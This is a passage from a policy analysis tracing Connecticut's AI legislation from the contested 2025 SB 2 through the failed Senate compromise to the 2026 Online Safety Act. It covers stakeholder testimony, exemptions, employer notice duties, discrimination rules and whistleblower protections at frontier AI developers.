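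In a March 28 letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2025), four groups urged legislators to reject SB 1249. They wrote that the bill's clause on discrimination merely restated a rule that "has never been in doubt." O'Keefe and Thierer had in effect conceded this by insisting that existing law already applied. The letter also argued that people cannot enforce their rights against a tool they do not know about, citing ProPublica's reporting that the health insurer Cigna had secretly used an algorithm to reject claims in bulk.

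This is a good reply to O'Keefe and Thierer. An applicant who receives a standard rejection email has little reason to suspect a scoring tool and cannot easily compare its results by race or age. Consumer Reports (2025) added that discrimination cases are hard to bring even when people know about the tool, because it is hard to see how the tool works and it partly replaces human decision-makers whose intent a court could examine. These arguments support notices and explanations more directly than they support risk policies or annual assessments, which most applicants would never see.

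The Cigna example also shows a weakness in SB 2. The bill treated any health insurer as fully compliant if it maintained a written AI program that met the state Insurance Commissioner's requirements. Policyholders would have learned about a claims algorithm only if the commissioner's rules required the insurer to tell them.

The state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, which enforces the discrimination laws that O'Keefe considered sufficient, strongly supported SB 2. Its executive director, Tanya Hughes, told the committee that training data reflects past discrimination and that only consistent oversight can counteract the resulting bias.

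### Who should be exempt

The Connecticut Hospital Association and several hospitals opposed the bill in nearly identical testimony and wanted an exemption for all health care uses of AI. Trinity Health, one of the hospitals, said SB 2 reached "practically every use of AI in healthcare" and called the bill's existing exemptions confusing. Hartford HealthCare proposed a narrower exemption for organizations that kept an inventory of their AI systems and monitored them.

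Trinity was right that the wording was confusing. One clause would have exempted health care providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, when they used AI to generate recommendations, but only if the recommendations were "not considered to be high risk." Most of the bill's duties concerned high-risk systems, so the clause would have exempted providers from very little. Even so, LeadingAge Connecticut, which represents providers of aging services, thanked lawmakers for exempting its members, and Consumer Reports objected to the exemption.

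The bill already exempted banks if their regulators' rules on AI were at least as strict as SB 2 and required regular audits for discrimination. The Connecticut Bankers Association wanted to remove these conditions, arguing that existing regulation made SB 2 unnecessary. If existing rules were as strict as SB 2, banks would have had to do little more than prove it to meet the conditions. An unconditional exemption would mainly have helped banks whose regulators required less.

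The American Staffing Association said that agencies could not possibly notify everyone whose résumé they screened by software. This is hard to accept when people apply through an agency's website, where the association itself suggested a pop-up notice. It is more plausible when an agency searches a database of people who have never contacted it. The association also wanted agencies exempted from impact assessments, arguing that they know little about how their tools work. But SB 2 was meant to reduce that problem by requiring developers to supply the information an assessment needed.

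Consumer groups wanted fewer exemptions and were most concerned about the one for any system intended to perform a "narrow procedural task," a term the bill did not define. EPIC's *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2* (2025) warned that companies might describe résumé screening as such a task. It cited the research on New York City's hiring law that CDT had used in 2024, which found that fewer than 20 of 391 employers had posted the required audits or notices.

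The dispute over "substantial factor" continued. An AI output now counted as one only if it altered the outcome of a decision; being able to alter it was no longer enough. The output also did not count if a person had meaningfully considered the data and could change the output. Consumer Reports objected that the Attorney General would have to work out what a recruiter would have decided without the tool, which even the recruiter might not know. It asked for wording like that of the 2024 version, which Colorado had adopted. The Consumer Technology Association wanted the definition to refer to the "principal basis" for a decision, which would probably have excluded a score that a recruiter weighed equally with an interview.

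### Liability and the right to sue

Consumer Reports and EPIC wanted to replace the duty of reasonable care with a ban on discriminatory systems. Taking care does not excuse an employer that discriminates, and the two groups saw no reason to treat discrimination by software more leniently. They also feared that the bill's rebuttable presumption would confuse juries and influence how courts read older civil-rights laws. But the presumption applied only in cases brought by the Attorney General, and the Connecticut Trial Lawyers Association praised the bill's protection for existing legal claims. These limits dealt with much of the legal risk, though they could not rule out confusion among jurors.

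A ban would have been reasonable for employers, who already have this obligation, but harsher on developers. Under EPIC's wording, a vendor that had tested its tool carefully could still have broken the law if the tool produced discriminatory results with one customer's applicants. The ACLU of Connecticut made the more modest request that companies be required to mitigate any discrimination their impact assessments revealed.

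EPIC and Consumer Reports also asked for a private right of action, arguing that an overstretched Attorney General might seldom act, as Consumer Reports had said in 2024. The Connecticut branch of the teachers' union AFT backed private lawsuits too. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) and the Consumer Technology Association welcomed exclusive enforcement by the Attorney General. The Consumer Technology Association also asked for a clause ruling out private suits, although the bill already contained one.

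The cure period caused a similar split. The Consumer Technology Association wanted more than 60 days to fix violations, and Consumer Reports wanted to abolish the cure period. EPIC accepted it for the first year only. That limit would have given companies time to learn the rules without encouraging them to wait until they were caught to comply.

### What the unions wanted

Ed Hawthorne, president of the Connecticut AFL-CIO, was as concerned with who would control AI at work as with discrimination. He wanted to require the state to bargain with its employees' unions over the use of AI in public work, and he proposed a joint labor-management committee to oversee AI training for state employees. AFSCME Council 4, which represents 30,000 workers, endorsed his suggestions. A later version of the bill required agencies to consult unions when studying generative AI, according to the Connecticut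 Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025). This would let unions comment but, unlike Hawthorne's bargaining proposal, would not oblige the state to negotiate.

Hawthorne also asked that public interests have an equal voice with companies in a working group on the state's use of AI, but EPIC called the group's membership "fair and balanced." In a joint statement published by the ACLU of Connecticut, nine organizations, including the AFL-CIO and AFT Connecticut, objected that the bill protected only state residents. It might have excluded someone who lived in Massachusetts and worked in Hartford, so they asked lawmakers to cover all Connecticut-based workers.

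### Divisions on both sides and the committee vote

The signatories wanted similar changes but took different positions on the bill. EPIC supported it, while the ACLU of Connecticut, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Consumer Reports offered to support it if the committee amended it. The state NAACP opposed it unless amended. Yet the ACLU of Connecticut (2025) announced that the coalition could not support the bill without certain changes, which is inconsistent with EPIC's testimony in support. The groups probably differed more in their negotiating tactics than in their views of what the law should contain.

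Industry was divided over the framework. Chamber of Progress and R Street rejected it. Workday supported the duty of care and the rebuttable presumption, and BSA supported risk management programs and impact assessments, though both wanted amendments. Workday, for example, thought the term "substantial factor" would cover some low-risk tools. The committee report attributes several of Workday's requests to the consulting firm Accenture, which took no position on the bill.

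The committee then revised the bill, giving each side something. Developers of general-purpose models would have duties only if a high-risk system could use the model, and would mainly have to supply information for impact assessments. The committee also dropped the copyright policy. For consumer groups, it narrowed the exemption for narrow tasks to exclude systems that were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. It did not change the definition of "substantial factor", the 1,000-consumer threshold or the ban on private lawsuits. The revision also introduced an apparent drafting error by requiring developers to report "previously disclosed" risks, when lawmakers presumably meant undisclosed ones.

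On March 21 the committee approved this version 17 to 4. CBIA's *Lawmakers Advance AI Regulatory Bills* acknowledges that the definitions had become clearer but says many employers could not afford the annual requirements.

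## From the May 2025 compromise to the 2026 law

Less than two months after the committee approved SB 2, Maroney gave up the bill's central duty, reasonable care, to win Republican votes in the Senate. On May 14, 2025, the Senate replaced the whole text with LCO 8540, an amendment he had sponsored with four Republican senators. One was Paul Cicarella of North Haven, the senior Republican senator on the General Law Committee. The Connecticut General Assembly's bill history shows that the Senate adopted both this amendment and LCO 8554, which made only a technical change.

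An earlier Maroney amendment, LCO 8188, never came to a vote, and the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy lists it as "uncalled." It kept the definition of algorithmic discrimination and would have given companies a financial reason to test for bias. In certain private lawsuits over discriminatory systems, an employer would not have had to pay punitive damages if it had followed the NIST framework or an equivalent, or had completed risk policies and assessments like those in SB 2. The protection did not cover wilful or grossly negligent conduct. The adopted amendment contained neither this incentive nor a duty to test.

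### What the compromise removed and kept

The adopted amendment deleted the duty of reasonable care and its supporting requirements: developers' documentation, integrators' contracts, deployers' risk policies and impact assessments, and the duty to report discrimination. It also deleted the rules for general-purpose models and for labeling AI-generated content. The Attorney General would still have had sole authority to enforce the bill, but the amendment removed the cure period.

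The remaining duties, due to start on October 1, 2026, concerned disclosure. The text from the Connecticut General Assembly still required that people be told when they were dealing with an AI system, notified before a high-risk system was used, and given an explanation after an adverse decision. The explanation had to give the main reasons for the decision, how far the system contributed to it, and what data the system used. The person could have corrected wrong personal data and appealed a decision that relied on it, with human review if technically feasible.

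Suppose a résumé tool gave applicants over 50 lower scores than equally qualified younger ones. Under SB 2, a rejected applicant would have learned that the score was a main reason for the rejection, which would have been useful evidence in a case under existing discrimination law. But the bill would not have let the applicant appeal if every fact on the résumé was correct, and it would not have required the employer to compare the tool's results by age.

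Consumer groups gained a broader definition of "substantial factor." The amendment restored the 2024 wording, which covered an AI output "capable of altering" a decision, as Consumer Reports had asked. But it removed health care from the list of consequential decisions. Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Senate Passage of Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025) still lists health care among the decisions companies would have to disclose, which does not match the adopted text.

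The conditional exemptions for banks and insurers also disappeared. CBIA's *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025) says that only the HIPAA exemption survived, but the amendment also exempted anyone "carrying out a contract with the federal government." Both exemptions applied to whole organizations, however they used AI. A hospital could therefore have screened job applicants with AI without telling them, and so could a defense manufacturer with a federal contract. Health insurers would have been exempt too, so the bill would not have exposed a secret claims algorithm like the one consumer groups had cited in March.

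### The vote and the second failure in the House

The Senate passed the amended bill 32 to 4 shortly before midnight. According to CT Mirror (2025), all 25 Democrats and seven of the 11 Republicans supported it. Cicarella thought the bill kept significant consumer protections while limiting companies' exposure to lawsuits. Tony Hwang, a Republican from Fairfield who voted no, still considered it premature and overreaching.

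Senator Gary Winfield, a New Haven Democrat who voted for the bill, made the strongest civil-rights criticism during the debate. He said the deleted provision on algorithmic discrimination had been important to him and other members of the Black and Puerto Rican Caucus. "This bill has a glaring hole in it," he said. Hours earlier, Maroney had told reporters that some algorithms appeared to disfavor names deemed "Black sounding." Winfield was right about the gap, because disclosure to individual applicants would not have required anyone to look for such a pattern.

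The one new provision for workers would have required employers giving notice of plant closings or mass layoffs to disclose whether the layoffs were related to AI or another technological change.

CBIA acknowledged that the Senate had made significant changes but objected that human review could still be costly. It warned that businesses would have to "meet with any consumer that disagrees with a decision." This was an exaggeration, because consumers could appeal only decisions based on incorrect data, and the appeal did not require a meeting. CBIA had a better case on the number of businesses affected, since the amendment did not exempt small employers and offered them only an education program run by the Attorney General. CBIA also worried that any substantive regulation of AI might discourage investment, and redrafting the disclosure rules could not have resolved that objection.

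Before the Senate reached its deal, Lamont told reporters he feared "a patchwork quilt of regulations," with Connecticut "probably stricter and broader than most." *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them* (Craven, 2025) reports that he also considered the state's consumer protection laws "really strong," though he supported the AI training and the ban on deepfake pornography. His remarks about strictness therefore concerned the earlier version of the bill and fit the amended one less well.

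Speaker Ritter made a House vote depend on the governor, as he had in 2024. "If they were able to get there with the administration, that's great," he told Craven. "We'd love to run the bill." The bill reached the House calendar on May 16, but the House took no action on it before the session ended on June 4. CT Mirror later attributed the bill's failure to a veto threat that Lamont maintained despite the compromise. Maroney had won over most Senate Republicans, but a House vote still depended on Lamont.

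### How Lamont came to accept a law

In 2026 Maroney tried a different approach with Senate Bill 5 (SB 5), "An Act Concerning Online Safety." The bill regulated AI in employment but left out lending, housing and most of the other decisions SB 2 had covered. It also included provisions on chatbots, social media, the most powerful AI models and job training.

The Senate's final amendment also included parts of two bills that Lamont supported. One part called for a regulatory "sandbox," in which companies could test products under relaxed rules. The other restricted young people's use of social media and AI chatbots. CT Mirror wrote that these changes "seem aimed at getting one key party on board: Lamont." For employment, SB 5 also adopted the principle from Lamont's 2025 bill that using AI is no defense to a discrimination claim.

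Lamont's office responded that SB 5 "provides helpful clarity and promotes user safety in specific use cases." This suggests that the narrower scope mattered to him, but he also stood to gain policies of his own, and the evidence does not show which mattered more. His earlier worry about a patchwork of state laws applied to SB 5 too, so he accepted at least some state regulation without waiting for Congress.

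His administration had also become less hostile. Daniel O'Keefe, the economic development commissioner who had opposed SB 2's new duties, supported several of SB 5's innovation programs. The Connecticut General Assembly's committee report, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), records no objection from him to the hiring rules.

The Senate passed SB 5 on April 21, again by 32 to 4, after Republican critics complained that they had received the final text too late to understand it. The House passed it without changes on May 1. Lamont signed it on May 27 as Public Act 26-15.

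### What employers must do

The employment rules cover technology that processes personal data and produces an output that is a substantial factor in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. OLR's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an analysis by the legislature's research office, defines a substantial factor as one that "meaningfully alters" an employment outcome. This is narrower than SB 2's "capable of altering," because an employer might argue that the output did not alter the outcome if its recruiter would have rejected the applicant anyway.

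From October 1, 2027, an employer that uses such technology must give written notice before making a decision. The notice must include:

- the technology's purpose and trade name, and the nature of the decision;
- the categories and sources of personal data it will use, and how it will assess them;
- the employer's contact details.

Employers must also tell applicants and employees when they are interacting directly with the technology, unless this is obvious. Vendors must give employers the information they need for these notices, but only if they marketed, configured or sold the technology for employment decisions. This settles part of the old argument about general-purpose systems. If a recruiter ranks applicants with a chatbot that its maker never offered for hiring, the employer must still notify the applicants, but this rule does not require the maker to give the employer any information.

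The earlier draft of SB 5 also included notices after decisions and an appeal process, and the committee report describes a right to correct third-party data. The American Staffing Association objected to the notices, saying agencies could not feasibly provide them. None of these three rights appears in OLR's analysis of the final text or in the list of employer duties in CBIA's *Senate Passes Sweeping AI Mandates* (2026). Applicants therefore learn in advance which tool an employer will use, but they have no right under these rules to find out why it scored them badly.

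The act's discrimination provisions took effect on October 1, 2026, a year before the notice rules apply. They amend the state's existing employment discrimination law, so a complaint can go to the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities. Courts and the commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing, including its quality, its results and how the employer responded to them. This is a better incentive than SB 2's rebuttable presumption because they can give good testing more weight than a superficial check. But the act does not require testing, and it rewards testing only if someone brings a complaint.

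Only the Attorney General can enforce the notice rules, and violations count as unfair trade practices. For violations through December 31, 2027, he may, but does not have to, give a company 60 days to fix the problem before he sues. The notice duties begin on October 1, 2027, so this provision covers only three months of violations. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026) lists written notice among the rights beginning on October 1, 2026, but OLR and Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* both give the 2027 date.

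### Whistleblowers at frontier developers

The act also protects employees responsible for managing serious risks at *frontier developers*, companies that train broadly capable AI models using more than a specified amount of computing power. These companies may not punish them for reporting a danger to public safety that they reasonably believe arises from a *catastrophic risk*. The definition covers foreseeable, material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight.

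Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also set up an anonymous internal reporting process by January 1, 2027. They must keep an employee who files a report informed about the investigation and generally brief officers and directors at least quarterly. The Attorney General can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. That is very little for companies this large, so his power to seek a court order is probably the stronger deterrent.

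Connecticut Voices for Children, an advocacy group, supported the whistleblower protections but considered the threshold for a catastrophic risk "extremely high." CCIA objected to the definitions of "foundation model" and "frontier developer." CBIA argued that existing whistleblower law was strong, and says it persuaded lawmakers to limit the rules to frontier developers.

### What business groups and unions wanted from SB 5

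CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) supports the act's training programs but objects that its discrimination clause "expands liability exposure." This objection is hard to reconcile with CBIA's March testimony that the employment provisions were unnecessary because existing law already protected employees. The clause adds liability only if a court would otherwise have accepted AI use as a defense, and consumer groups had argued in 2025 that no court would. CBIA's concern about cost is more plausible, since small employers must also prepare the notices. CBIA says its lobbying helped secure narrower disclosure rules, trade-secret protection and enforcement by the Attorney General alone. It also warned that the act might cover scheduling algorithms, but according to OLR's analysis, the act excludes scheduling decisions.

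On April 29, two days before the House vote, CTA (2026) asked the House to amend SB 5 so that its definitions matched NIST's and its duties reflected each company's actual control over a system. It also asked lawmakers to wait and see how California's and New York's laws on AI models performed before adding another. The House made none of these changes. Chamber of Progress and CCIA opposed the bill outright at the March hearing, and NetChoice, another technology trade group, wanted lawmakers to pass only the workforce programs. Hospitals called the employment provisions unworkable. They had won an exemption in the 2025 compromise, but the 2026 rules cover them as employers, though not their clinical tools.

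Unions welcomed the bill's direction but wanted much stronger rules. The Connecticut AFL-CIO asked for an impact assessment before any employer deployed a covered tool, meaningful human review of every AI decision, and a private right of action. SEIU 32BJ, a service workers' union, called the bill a "promising start" and also wanted workers to be able to sue. Several unions asked lawmakers to make AI a mandatory subject of collective bargaining. Instead, the Senate removed a clause that would have kept the state's use of AI from interfering with its existing union contracts. The state's Department of Administrative Services had warned that the clause could delay modernization. The unions did keep the layoff disclosure from the 2025 compromise.

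### The act compared with earlier demands

| Subject | What Public Act 26-15 provides | Who had asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Automated decisions in employment, with separate rules for chatbots, social media and frontier developers | FPF wanted a more targeted bill in 2025; consumer groups wanted broad coverage, and CBIA opposed the employment rules |
| Impact assessments | None for private employers; state agencies must assess certain AI systems | CBIA opposed annual assessments; CDT and the AFL-CIO wanted assessments |
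| Notice and explanation | Written notice before a decision; no general right to an explanation afterward | Consumer groups and unions wanted notice; the American Staffing Association opposed notices after decisions |
| Discrimination | Using AI is no defense under existing employment law; testing may count as evidence | Lamont proposed a similar no-defense rule in 2025; consumer groups wanted duties to prevent discrimination |
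| Cure period | 60 days, at the Attorney General's discretion, for violations through 2027 | The Consumer Technology Association wanted more than 60 days in 2025; EPIC accepted a cure period for one year |
| Private right of action | None for the employment notice rules | Business groups opposed private suits; unions, EPIC and Consumer Reports wanted them |

Private enforcement survived in one area. According to CBIA, people can sue over violations of the chatbot rules for minors, which take effect on January 1, 2027. The social media rules take effect on January 1, 2028, according to BCLP's *Connecticut's Online Safety Act* (2026).

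### What happened to Colorado's law

In May 2025 the House Republican leader, Vincent Candelora, cited Colorado as evidence that one state could not regulate AI alone. Colorado amended its law in May 2026, and Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* describes the amended law as emphasizing notice, explanations, data correction and human review rather than mandatory bias testing. This retreat brought Colorado's law close to Connecticut's failed 2025 compromise, though according to Proskauer it is still broader than the law Connecticut enacted.
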